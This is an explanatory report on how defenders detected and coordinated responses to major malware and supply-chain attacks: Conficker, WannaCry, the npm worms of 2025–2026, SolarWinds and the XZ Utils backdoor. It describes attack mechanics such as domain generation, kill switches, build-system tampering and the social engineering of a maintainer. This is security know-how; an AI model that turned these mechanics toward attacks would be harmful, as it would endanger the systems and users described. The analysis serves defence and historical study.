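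A registry keeps the master list of domain names with a given ending, and can block a name without anybody buying it. Only three companies ran the registries for all five endings that Conficker A used, so together they could block all of its domain names, but their contracts with ICANN required fees for each registration. On 28 January, day 68, nine people set up a mailing list to coordinate the work, and Support Intelligence asked ICANN for help with the cost.

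Six days later many of the people they needed were in Atlanta for a conference on domain name security, which ICANN had arranged for other reasons. Researchers, Microsoft, the three companies, an FBI representative, and ICANN's managers and lawyers met there and agreed on a plan. Researchers would send each registry its daily list of domain names, and the registry would block them. ICANN agreed to waive its fees, which no one had asked it to do before. China's registry, which has close ties to the government, joined as soon as a public holiday was over.

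The group announced itself on 12 February, day 83, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Conficker's author. By then the group had secured every Conficker domain name for the next ten days, according to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*, an extract from a Microsoft report.

Most of the delay came before anyone asked ICANN. After that, agreement and action took about two weeks. Researchers had discussed Conficker on several private mailing lists throughout December, but Microsoft's representative told the Rendon Group that version B "escalated" the threat. The coordination lag up to the Atlanta meeting was 73 days if recognition dates from Microsoft's first alert, or 36 days if it dates from the appearance of version B.

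Most of the core members already knew one another, as the Unix experts had in 1988. This made trust easier but left out people who could have helped. One researcher who joined more than a month late said that "nobody invited us".

The group was far too slow to stop the spread. By late December SRI estimated that Conficker A had infected between 1 million and 1.5 million computers, and B was also spreading through USB sticks and weak passwords. Blocking domain names targeted the worm's command channel and did nothing to stop new infections. Defenders had much more time to act against the command channel, because they could compute each day's names months ahead and the worm's author needed days or weeks to write a version that did not depend on them.

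### The author's answers

SRI received Conficker B++ on 16 February, four days after the announcement. It was a small revision that changed three of B's 297 subroutines and added about 39. But it could accept a signed program directly from any address on the Internet, so it no longer depended on domain names. Porras and colleagues thought this change might be a response to the group, or simply a more efficient way to send updates.

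Conficker's author probably took longer than four days to adapt. A news site had reported on 6 February that two companies planned to register Conficker's domain names in advance, and the author could have noticed the missing names weeks before that. The author may well have started work on B++ before the group went public.

Conficker C was a much bigger change. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day, spread over about 110 endings, most of them belonging to countries. It also stopped infected machines from reaching security companies' websites and shut down programs that might remove it. Infected machines could pass updates to each other over a peer-to-peer network, without a central server.

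The 50,000 names were less useful to the author than they look, because each machine tried only 500 of them a day, chosen at random. One registered name would reach about 1% of machines, and the author would have needed 69 to reach half of them in a day. Suppose the group overlooked one name in 10,000. With A's list, it would miss a name about every 40 days, exposing every machine with A that day. With C's list, it would miss about five names a day, exposing about 5% of machines with C. The average daily share exposed would only double, from 2.5% to 5%, while the defenders would have 200 times as many names to block. Some members of the group suspected that the author's main purpose was to waste their time.

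The two main accounts date these events differently. The Rendon Group dates B++ to 16 February in its text but 20 February in a table, and C to late February in the text but 4 March in the table. Piscitello describes only one new version, which he says was reported to Microsoft on 20 February and used the 50,000 names. He probably treated two versions as one, because Microsoft used "C" for the version SRI called B++. He also dates Conficker E, the update that came over the peer-to-peer network, to 1 April, while the Rendon Group gives both 7 and 8 April. The most reliable date is 16 February for B++, because SRI recorded it when it received the file.

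Defenders had meanwhile become much faster at analysing the worm. Researchers had needed about four weeks to decode the names in Conficker A. SRI International's *Conficker Diary* (2009) shows that SRI published its description of B++ two days after receiving that version. SRI captured C on 5 March and published an analysis on 8 March. Several members told the Rendon Group that if this work had taken six months, the whole effort would have come too late.

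### A hundred registries by 1 April

The author had written the start date into Conficker C's code, which gave the defenders a deadline. The Rendon Group says the defenders had less than three weeks to organise more than 100 countries. They had 24 days if the count starts from SRI's analysis.

ICANN had never tried to contact all the country registries in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong, or led to people with no authority to act. ICANN's staff sent each registry its own list of domain names, and the group prepared a briefing on the threat and what to do about it. Some registries had to check their national law first. One accused ICANN of threatening it. Others refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello points out that even a day's wait for a judge is a problem when the list changes daily.

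The accounts also differ on how many registries took part. Microsoft's report says that ICANN had all 110 cooperating by 1 April. The Rendon Group says that the "vast majority" cooperated, and that a few said the request would break their national rules. It also says that the working group blocked all of the names on 1 April. Microsoft probably overstates the cooperation, since Piscitello, who worked for ICANN, also recalls refusals.

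The group had to check names constantly as it blocked them, because some of the generated names already had owners. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines were due to contact it on 13 March. The airline redirected the address to one of the group's sinkholes before then. Most members had full-time jobs and did this work in the evenings and at weekends.

The Rendon Group reports that the working group failed to register two domain names in March 2009, on the 10th and the 17th, and that machines infected with Conficker B used them to upgrade to Conficker C. Elsewhere the same report gives the number as three, and *New Scientist* describes one, on 15 March. Some machines had already upgraded on 5 March. Nearly a million eventually upgraded, and on 19 March one member of the working group wrote to the others that they had lost the battle.

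By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people, too many for quick decisions, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. Members had split into smaller groups in mid-March for tasks such as analysing the code and registering domain names. They later wished they had done so sooner, although the smaller groups did not always keep one another informed.

Nothing happened on 1 April, though news coverage had built it up as a day of disaster. Six days later the worm's author used the peer-to-peer network to send Conficker E to machines infected with C. E installed one program that sent spam and another that tried to sell fake antivirus software. The group could do nothing about this, because infected machines did not need a registry to find one another. CAIDA, the San Diego research centre, explains that they scanned the Internet, using port numbers calculated from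 each machine's address and the current week. SRI published its full study of the network, *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009), on 21 September, 200 days after capturing the code.

### The small part that governments played

One member of the working group told the Rendon Group that the US government's contribution was "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Staff of US-CERT, the federal computer emergency team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March 2009, almost four months after the worm appeared. Police and other agencies from several countries followed the discussion, but members complained that these agencies took information and gave none back. Some members found their research repeated word for word in classified briefings, without credit.

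That picture is a little too harsh, because the US government funded SRI's research, and Piscitello lists the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Defense among those who monitored the worm and cooperated against it before the group formed. Much of this contact seems to have been between individuals who knew one another, which would explain why the group as a whole saw so little of it.

Conficker infected computers of the British, French and German armed forces. In May 2009 President Obama cited the "disorganized response to Conficker" as evidence that federal agencies coordinated badly. Members of the working group disagreed about what governments should have done. Several thought a leading role for the United States would have made it harder to get other countries to help.

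### Did the group succeed?

Conficker's author never used the botnet for a major attack, and all but one of the working group members interviewed counted this as at least a qualified success for the group. They were judging their own work, though, and they also reviewed the Rendon Group's draft of the study. Two of them had helped to get the study funded, according to the working group's archive page, *Conficker Working Group*.

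The author may not have wanted to do more. The Rendon Group concludes that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". Conficker A began checking for instructions on 26 November, and nobody systematically blocked the domain names it used until shortly before Christmas. For about three weeks the author could have commanded a botnet approaching a million machines, yet neither account records any large update or attack in that time. In April, while the security industry was watching, the author easily reached the machines infected with Conficker C and used them for an ordinary fraud. Joe Stewart of the security firm SecureWorks believed that the author had never intended to use the 50,000 names, and told *New Scientist*, "They misdirected us."

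But when the group missed a domain name in March, the author used it. So the author was still trying to reach machines through domain names a month after the Atlanta meeting, and would presumably have updated many more machines if more names had been available. Several million machines had only A or B, which lacked C's peer-to-peer network, and they stayed largely out of the author's reach. The group deserves credit for that, but nobody knows whether it prevented a disaster, because nobody knows what the author wanted to do with those machines.

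Zeus, a malicious program that earned criminals large profits, was spreading in the same period, and one member of the working group thought it had grown so big partly because "we were all working on Conficker". Another, asked whether the community could have handled two such threats at once, answered "no chance". Some country registries later stopped blocking Conficker C's domain names because of the expense or doubts about their legal position.

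Piscitello concludes that blocking names at registries does not scale, since a malware writer can add more names and registries. ICANN did make one part of the response permanent. Under a new procedure, registries for generic top-level domains such as .com can report a threat and get a contract waiver, so the next group would not have to negotiate one from scratch.

### Faster patches and slow repairs

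Microsoft could act without anyone's agreement, and it had become much faster over the previous five years. Mador and colleagues compare its response to Conficker B with its response to three earlier Windows worms:

| | Blaster, August 2003 | Sasser, April 2004 | Zotob, August 2005 | Conficker B, December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and instructions | Within 1 day | Within 2 hours | 2 days before the worm | Before the worm was public |
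| Online guidance | Within 10 days | Within 2 days | Same day | 69 days before the worm |
| Free removal tool | Within 38 days | Within 3 days | Within 3 days | Within 16 days |
| Systems updated in first week | 36 million | 95 million | 127 million | 409 million |
| First known attack on the flaw | 11 days after the patch | 4 days after | 2 days after | 11 days before |

Attackers had also become faster, so Microsoft needed much of its own gain in speed just to keep up. It learned of the first attack on the flaw Blaster exploited 11 days after releasing the patch, but of attacks on the flaw Conficker exploited 11 days before releasing the patch (17 days, by the dates in the same presentation).

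The last column also depends on counting from Conficker B, which appeared after Conficker A had been spreading for 38 days. Microsoft updated its removal tool on 11 January 2009, 51 days after A appeared, which was slower than for Blaster. Mador and colleagues note that the initial outbreak did not require a special release of the tool. Even counted from A, the online guidance came about a month before the worm, a great improvement on 2003.

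None of these measures shows how long machines stayed infected. The removal tool could not help people who did not update their computers, and Conficker switched off automatic updates on the machines it infected. Remote repair was hardly possible, because the worm accepted only programs signed by its author. Rodney Joffe of Neustar, which ran the .biz registry, argued that a Canadian law banning people from running programs on others' computers without permission also stopped defenders from disabling the worm.

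The group set up a team to clean infected machines only after 1 April, and members called the cleanup an "absolute failure" and a "complete failure". One thought the group should never have attempted it. Another wished the group had started on the first day by contacting Internet providers with infected customers.

Nobody knows exactly how many computers Conficker infected. The security company F-Secure estimated 15 million at the peak. Each copy of the worm kept a count of the machines it had infected, and F-Secure had proposed adding up these counts. Porras and colleagues found that the totals were far too high, probably because the worm could infect the same machine repeatedly and count it each time. In early 2009 they put active infections at under 1 million for Conficker A and under 3 million for Conficker B. The Rendon Group, however, says that nearly everyone came to accept a figure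 above 5 million.

The number of infected machines fell slowly. In October 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation, a volunteer group that tracks botnets, estimated that about 7 million systems had Conficker A, B or C. By 2011 roughly 2 million computers still had A or B, according to SecurityWeek. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found nearly a million infected machines in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, six years after defenders took over the domain names, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet. A year or so later the working group counted just over 600,000 addresses, according to *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*. These figures mix computers with Internet addresses, but together they suggest that infections halved about every twenty months.

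No current worldwide count of Conficker infections appears to exist. The newest figure is for 2017, when the security firm Trend Micro recorded more than 2.5 million, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. This is a total for the year, so it does not show that the number of infected machines had risen again.

Some old infections have survived in factories and other industrial sites. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, describes companies that install network monitoring at such sites for the first time in years and find 10 to 70 different worms. Many of the infections are more than ten years old. The computers are too old to run modern security software, and the companies cannot replace them soon because production depends on them.

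## WannaCry in 2017 and the npm package worms of 2025

Conficker generated hundreds of domain names a day, and blocking them took an international effort. WannaCry, which broke out on 12 May 2017, looked up a single fixed domain name. One researcher stopped its spread the same day by registering that name, without knowing that doing so would stop it.

### WannaCry: one afternoon and one week

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched in March 2017. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published attack tools from the US National Security Agency, including one that used this flaw. Owners of vulnerable machines therefore had about two months to install the patch before the attack, including a few weeks after the leak had made the need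 obvious. The worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an inquiry by the UK's public spending auditor into the attack's effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had asked hospitals on 17 March, 56 days before the outbreak, and again on 28 April to install the patch. It had no formal way to check whether they had done so and no power to make them. By 12 May it had inspected 88 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and none had passed.

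Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who registered the name, told his side in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). Together with the auditors' timeline, it gives the course of the day in British time:

| 12 May 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 09:00 | WannaCry begins to spread |
| Late morning | The first trusts report problems |
| 13:06 | NHS England's emergency team first hears of the attack |
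| About 14:30 | Hutchins comes home from lunch, and soon afterwards registers the domain name |
| 16:00 | NHS England declares a major incident |
| 18:23 | Hutchins asks an employee to examine the worm's code |
| 18:45 | NHS England decides that it will lead the response |

Hutchins was supposed to be on holiday that week. He saw posts on a British platform for sharing news of threats about health service computers failing across the country at once, which suggested something that spread by itself. Another researcher helped him get a copy of the worm. He ran it on a test machine, saw it look up an unregistered domain name, and registered the name.

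Each copy of WannaCry tried to contact that name and shut down if it got an answer. The worm stopped as soon as the name went live, but nobody yet understood why. Hutchins had sent the copy to an analyst, who could not get it to run. The employee who examined the code reported, wrongly, that registering the name had set off the encryption. Then Darien Huss of the security firm Proofpoint posted the opposite conclusion on Twitter, and Hutchins confirmed it by running the worm with and without access to the name. Hutchins dates the registration to the afternoon. The auditors date the halt to the evening, which is probably when people understood it.

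The worm stopped spreading before the health service had settled who was in charge. It settled this nearly ten hours after the outbreak began and more than five and a half hours after NHS England's emergency team heard of it. The Department of Health had a plan for cyber attacks that assigned roles to national and local bodies, but had never tested it locally. The Department normally led on cyber security and NHS England on major incidents, and at first it was unclear which category the attack fell into. Hospitals called NHS England, NHS Digital or the local police.

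Several bodies also sent advice at once, much of it by email. Many trusts had no email because the worm had infected their systems or they had shut them down as a precaution. Of the 80 trusts that suffered disruption, 46 were not infected. Some had switched off systems because no central advice had reached them in time, much as sites disconnected themselves during the Morris worm outbreak in 1988. Staff used telephones and WhatsApp instead, which trusts and national bodies said worked well.

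Repairs took days. NHS England asked every provider to confirm by midnight on Friday that it had installed the patch or dealt with its infections. By Sunday evening, 44% of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches. Two of the five hospitals that had turned away emergency patients were still doing so on Tuesday. NHS England declared the incident over at 17:30 on 19 May, a week after it began, and estimated that the NHS had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

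Comparing Hutchins's few hours with that week would be unfair, because his task was much narrower. He stopped new infections but could not restore files or keep a casualty department open. The delay on the first afternoon is harder to excuse, because the Department had received two warnings about cyber attacks in July 2016. It did not publish its formal response until a year later, two months after WannaCry.

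### How much was luck?

Hutchins's part in stopping WannaCry was less accidental than the title of his account suggests. His job was to find and register the unused names that malicious software looks up, and he had registered several thousand in the previous year. Registering them let him count infected machines and have their owners warned. A platform for sharing malware already existed, and he knew whom to ask for a copy of WannaCry. Huss was reading the same code at the time, so somebody would probably have found the name within a day or so without Hutchins.

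Stopping WannaCry this way depended on a lucky feature of its design. Hutchins believed that the worm's author had meant to detect analysts' test systems, some of which answer for any domain name, registered or not. Another malicious program, Necurs, runs the same test with five random names, so registering one of them would achieve nothing. WannaCry's author used the same name in every copy, so anyone who registered it could stop the worm worldwide. As Hutchins warned at the time, the author could have removed the check and released the worm again.

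A day's delay in disarming the worm would probably have disrupted more organisations. By September 2017 NHS bodies had found 92 further organisations whose machines had contacted the domain but still worked. Some were only doing security checks, but the worm had presumably reached others after Hutchins disarmed it. England was also lucky that the attack came on a Friday, because most family doctors' practices close at weekends and had two days to patch before Monday.

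### September 2025: a worm in a code library

JavaScript programmers take much of their code from npm, a public library run by GitHub, where one package often depends on many others. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through this library using stolen credentials. When a developer or an automated build system installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys. If it found an npm key, it added itself to up to 20 of the developer's own packages and published new versions of them. The worm could spread only when someone installed an infected package, but developers install packages routinely.

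The security company ReversingLabs identified the first known malicious upload, at 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025. The sequence from there was:

| Event | Date | Time since first upload |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed public warning | 15 September, 23:23 UTC | 29 hours |
| Spread nearly over | Morning of 16 September | About a day and a half |
| First known government alert | 17 September | 3 days |
| GitHub announces new rules for npm | 22 September | 8 days |
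| US government alert | 23 September | 9 days |
| npm offers human approval of each new version | May 2026 | About 8 months |

As with WannaCry, an individual played a large part. StepSecurity, another security company, credits the discovery to the user franky47, who posted a public notice on GitHub. Socket published its analysis within the hour, according to the timeline in Semgrep's *NPM Packages Using Secret Scanning Tools to Steal Credentials* (2025). GitHub says in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it received notice of the attack on 14 September, the day of the first upload. ReversingLabs and Socket date their discoveries to the 15th, so GitHub may have given the date of the attack rather than the date it was notified.

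GitHub then removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that matched the worm. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that by the morning of 16 September, Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido had seen no newly infected package for about six hours. The coordination lag was short because GitHub controlled the npm registry and could act on a warning without asking anyone, whereas the group fighting Conficker had to persuade more than 100 domain registries to cooperate.

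Published counts of the infected packages range from under 200 to over 500, probably because the higher figures count versions. Kaspersky (2025) found 530 infected versions of 190 packages. Krebs on Security had already reported 187 packages on 16 September, so the worm infected very few more after that.

Governments were too late to affect the outbreak. Their earliest known alert came from the UAE Cyber Security Council on 17 September. The US cyber security agency, CISA, followed on 23 September with *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), which advised developers to return to "known safe releases" from before 16 September, although infected versions had been appearing since the 14th. The CERT Coordination Center, which DARPA founded after the Morris worm, contacted GitHub about the incident on 24 September, nine days after Socket's public warning, and published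 *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) on 29 September. The alerts may still have helped with the clean-up, since anyone who had installed an infected package needed to replace every stolen key.

Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute who had worked on the Slammer and flash worm studies, told Krebs on Security that npm should immediately require a person to approve every publication. GitHub's plan partly met this demand. It would make publishing keys expire after seven days, require a second proof of identity from people who publish from their own computers, and encourage "trusted publishing", in which a project's build system gets temporary permission instead of a permanent key that could be stolen. GitHub announced the plan on Monday 22 September, according to Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security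 after malware campaigns* (2025), but phased the changes in gradually to avoid disrupting its users.

### November 2025: a faster response and a bigger outbreak

The second wave came on 24 November, 71 days after the first and 63 days after GitHub announced its plan. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports 796 infected packages across 1,092 versions, about four times as many packages as in September.

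The attacker had changed the worm considerably. Each copy could now infect up to 100 of a developer's packages instead of 20. If it found no usable GitHub login on a machine, it looked for one that the worm had stolen from another victim and posted publicly. It also let the attacker send commands to infected machines later, and its code was harder for scanners to recognise. If it could neither spread nor send out stolen data, it tried to delete the user's files.

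The response was nevertheless faster. Researchers identified the worm on the day it broke out, and Datadog saw no infected upload after 18:00 UTC. The worm therefore spread for less than a day, compared with about a day and a half in September. Researchers probably recognised it almost immediately, because security companies had seen the first worm and the second one labelled its stolen data "The Second Coming". Datadog inferred that npm might have blocked further uploads, though the worm may also have been running out of packages it could reach. The theft continued after the uploads stopped. Datadog found more than 14,000 public collections of stolen data, and new ones were still appearing the next day.

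Defenders cut the outbreak's duration by at least a third between September and November, but the November outbreak was still much larger because the worm infected at least 33 packages an hour, up from about five. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), published eight days later, interpreted the short gap between variants as a sign of an organised opponent who studied the company's defences. The post also notes that attackers can hoard stolen keys and start again weeks or months later, so they may not have spent all ten weeks redesigning the worm.

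### More waves in 2026

Similar attacks continued in April 2026, when the "Mini Shai-Hulud" campaign first hit packages related to the software company SAP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. A much larger wave began on 11 May with 42 packages from TanStack, a widely used set of web tools. Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* reports that within five hours the attackers had published over 400 malicious versions of 172 packages in npm and PyPI, the equivalent library for Python.

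According to the Internet company Akamai, the May attackers hijacked TanStack's build process and published through npm's trusted publishing system, one of the recommended defences. The build system obtained temporary permission for them, so they did not need to steal a permanent key. The next day, copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub. After that, other people could launch new waves, so the time between waves became a poor measure of how quickly any one attacker adapted.

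ChainDrop appeared in early August, and Microsoft found it in more than 400 packages from unrelated publishers. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a count from Aikido three times as high. The affected packages were installed more than two billion times a month, according to Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026). ChainDrop typically ran through scripts that start automatically during installation. Version 12 of npm's software turns such scripts off by default, and Microsoft advised people to update to it. Many users had not yet installed it, as had happened with the fix for Code Red.

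*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September a version of the worm that researchers had already documented returned after 111 days and got past npm's scanning in four package releases. Another wave infected the official Tensorlake package in October. By then Microsoft had found a component in ChainDrop that could destroy data if the victim cancelled a stolen key, and *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) describes the same trap in the Tensorlake attack. In 2025 CISA had told victims to replace all their keys immediately, but doing this on an infected machine was now dangerous, and Microsoft told victims to do it from a clean one.

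GitHub could remove packages faster if its scanners did so automatically. It has a person confirm each detection first because people publish more than 30,000 packages on npm every day, and it estimates that a false alarm rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. ReversingLabs has proposed an emergency button that would pause all new publications during an outbreak, but a person would still have to decide when to use it.

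Some of the rules GitHub introduced in 2026 slow the worm down instead. Since May, package owners have been able to require a person's approval before a new version is published, which is close to what Weaver asked for, though it is optional. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's packages, has waited until a new version is three days old before suggesting it, unless the version fixes a security flaw. Both 2025 outbreaks stopped growing in less than three days, so projects that waited would have escaped them. The wait doesn't protect developers who install new versions by hand, and it helps only if somebody finds the infection within the three days.

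## The hidden intrusions at SolarWinds and in XZ Utils, 2020–2024

In 2020 SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes tools for managing computer networks, unknowingly sent its customers updates containing a hidden entrance for Russian spies. Nobody noticed for about eight months, so waiting three days before installing new software would not have protected those customers. Worms get noticed because their spread causes odd traffic, crashes or sudden failures in many places at once, all of which spies try to avoid.

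### SolarWinds: nine months unnoticed

SolarWinds' Orion software monitors an organisation's network, and many US federal agencies used it. The main dates come from GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), from SolarWinds and from FireEye, the security company that discovered the intrusion:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Intruders enter SolarWinds' network |
| October 2019 | They test whether they can insert code into Orion |
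| 20 February 2020 | They begin to insert working malicious code |
| March–June 2020 | SolarWinds releases the tampered updates |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
| Late November 2020 | FireEye finds an intruder in its own network |
| 8 December | FireEye announces that a state has probably attacked it |
| 12 December | FireEye tells SolarWinds that Orion is the source |
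| 13 December | FireEye publishes ways to detect the code, and federal agencies receive an emergency directive |
| By 15 December | Defenders control the domain name that the code contacts |
| 16 December | US agencies announce a joint response group |

Investigators moved the estimated date of entry back as they learned more. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. A few months later, SolarWinds reported that the intruders had been inside for at least nine months before the October 2019 test, though it still did not know exactly when or how they got in. The intruders were detected about nine months after the first working malicious code, 13 months after the test, and at least about 22 months after the break-in.

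The intruders tampered with the automated system that turns Orion's source code into a finished program, so new versions of Orion came out containing their code, later named Sunburst. They did not change the source code itself, where a programmer might have spotted the alteration. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the compromised versions. Sunburst reached customers who updated promptly, as security specialists advise, whereas Code Red had mostly hurt people who were slow to update.

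Most of these customers did not interest the intruders. SolarWinds estimates that they used Sunburst to hack fewer than 100. On those networks they stole login credentials and used them to log in and out as employees would. They removed Sunburst from SolarWinds' systems in June, presumably because they had enough victims, so the number of customers exposed to it stopped growing about five months before anyone noticed. Doubling time is of little use for a threat like this, because the harm depends mainly on how long the intruders can read their victims' mail and documents.

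### A second phone

FireEye found the intruders by following up an alert it received in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. The *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) explains that such alerts are common when popular new phones come out, but FireEye's staff checked with the employee and learned that the employee had not registered it.

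By then the intruders had been in FireEye's network for "several months", according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. They would work for three hours one day and then stay away for a week.

FireEye still had to find out how the intruders had got in. About 100 investigators followed every other lead first. The earliest trace of the intruders was on a server running Orion, so the investigators took apart the Orion update, which contained 18,000 files. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2022), the record of a hearing in February 2021, Mandia says that finding the code took thousands of hours and that an Orion update was "the last place you'd look". FireEye's business is investigating intrusions, and few of the other victims could have done the same.

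Others had seen signs of the intrusion earlier. SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that were probably related to Sunburst. It had investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. The other came in November 2020, shortly before or at about the same time as FireEye's alert. Volexity, another security firm, had dealt with several intrusions by the same group, and DomainTools noted that in some of them the group had remained "undetected for several years".

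The US Securities and Exchange Commission later sued SolarWinds over its statements about security. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2023), the commission alleged that a customer that had been attacked asked whether SolarWinds had seen similar activity, and that an employee said it had not, then wrote in an October 2020 message that he had "lied". The commission dropped the case in 2025 before trial.

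These people did not pool their evidence. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that information about attacks too often stays in silos, within government as well as in companies. Mandia attributed this to companies' fear of lawsuits, bad publicity and a falling share price if they admit to a breach. FireEye had no legal duty to report, and the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, wondered whether "we" would "still be in the dark today" if it had kept quiet.

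Smith and several senators favoured mandatory reporting. It would probably have helped once somebody understood what had happened, but it might not have made the discovery much earlier. The companies that investigated the first support case shared information with one another but still missed Sunburst.

### Three days to act, more than a year to clean up

The response sped up once FireEye knew that Orion was the source. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. That night CISA issued *ED 21-01* (2020), an emergency directive to federal civilian agencies. Agencies that used SolarWinds products had to report to CISA by noon on Monday 14 December that they had complied.

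FireEye had also found a way to switch Sunburst off through the domain name it contacted, and worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to do so. Krebs on Security (2020) reported on 15 December that the domain appeared to have changed hands. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced their joint response group the next day.

If detection is dated from the phone alert and recognition from 12 December, the recognition lag was two or three weeks and the coordination lag about a day. The group that fought Conficker needed more than a month to agree on a plan, but it had to ask registries and ICANN for voluntary help. In the SolarWinds case, CISA could give orders to federal agencies, and only three companies had to cooperate to switch off Sunburst.

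Containment took much longer. Switching off Sunburst did not remove intruders who had already stolen credentials, because they no longer needed it to get in. Agencies had kept different amounts of network activity data, which limited what investigators could learn. GAO also reports that sharing information between agencies was "often slow, difficult, and time consuming". When GAO published its review in January 2022, 13 months after the directive, CISA and some of the affected agencies were still working on their response. They had already finished responding to attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail software that became public only in March 2021.

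### XZ Utils: 28 months of preparation

Someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a set of compression tools widely used on Linux systems, without having to break in. Lasse Collin had maintained the tools for years as an unpaid hobby, and Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) shows how Jia Tan took over much of his role.

Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement on 29 October 2021, and more followed. Between April and June 2022, Collin received complaints about slow progress from accounts under two other names. He replied that his health limited what he could do, and the person using one of the accounts urged him to hand the project to someone else. The accounts' email addresses appear nowhere else on the Internet, so the attacker probably invented both identities. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and first published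 a version of XZ Utils in March 2023.

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data. The next day's release included a script, missing from the public source code, that built the backdoor into the library. On several major Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on these systems without logging in.

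The attacker had spent 848 days preparing this release, and the backdoor lasted 33 days before Debian, a Linux distributor, withdrew it. The detection lag was about 29 months counted from Jia Tan's first contribution, but for most of that time there was no malicious code to find. Cox considers the early contributions harmless even in hindsight. During that period, an investigator would have had to suspect the people involved and check, for instance, whether the impatient strangers existed.

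### Half a second

Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that remote logins on a pre-release version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. In his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the tampered library and 0.3 without it. The extra half second came from the backdoor searching the computer's memory for the functions it needed. Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. At first he thought someone had compromised only Debian's copy of the library.

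Others had seen the Valgrind errors before him. They appeared on Red Hat's Linux systems from 4 March, in the part of the code where the backdoor started. Jia Tan published a decoy fix on 8 March and the next day replaced the backdoor files with a version meant to avoid the errors, claiming that the original test files contained random data that nobody could reproduce. People were sending their bug reports to Jia Tan, who was therefore able to adapt the backdoor within five days of the first reports, before anyone knew it existed.

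The attacker may have been in a hurry. Since late January, developers had been discussing a change to another component for ordinary technical reasons. The change would have defeated the attack by stopping the login program from loading the library. They accepted it on 5 March, so the backdoor had to reach the main Linux systems before the change did. Cox cites the security researcher Kevin Beaumont's speculation that this sped up the attacker's schedule. Haste could explain why the backdoor was slow and caused errors.

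### Withdrawn before the announcement

Red Hat says that Freund wrote to Debian's security team on 27 March, while Cox's timeline dates both his discovery of the problem and his report to the 28th. Debian went back to an older version of the library on 28 March, less than 48 hours after his report on either account. The public did not know until Freund published his warning at 15:51 UTC on 29 March. Red Hat reports that the affected distributors then withdrew the library "immediately", but neither account gives the hour.

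Before the announcement, 48 organisations, including software companies and national response teams, worked on the problem privately through a system run by CISA. The secrecy seems to have held, since on 28 March Jia Tan was still asking Ubuntu, another Linux distributor, to adopt the tampered version.

Distributors could act quickly because each one controlled its own software repository and could revert to an older version. Few machines needed repair, since the tampered library had reached mostly pre-release systems. Had it gone undetected for a few more months, it might have reached many servers, and each owner would have had to learn of the problem and install the fix.

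The Intercept (2024) describes Freund's discovery as inadvertent, and it was lucky. But people test pre-release systems to find faults before everyone else gets them, and Freund was able to trace a slow login to individual processor instructions. FireEye also found its intrusion because a skilled person looked into something odd that could easily have had an innocent explanation. Both intrusions might have gone on for much longer if the XZ backdoor had been faster and the SolarWinds spies had not registered a phone. Nobody knows how many other intrusions have gone unnoticed because they caused nothing odd enough to investigate.

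### How long intruders usually stay

The detection lag for a single victim is called dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, the company that Mandia founded in 2004 and that now belongs to Google. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions it investigated during 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
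| Median dwell time | 11 days | 14 days |
| Victim found the intrusion itself | 43% | 52% |
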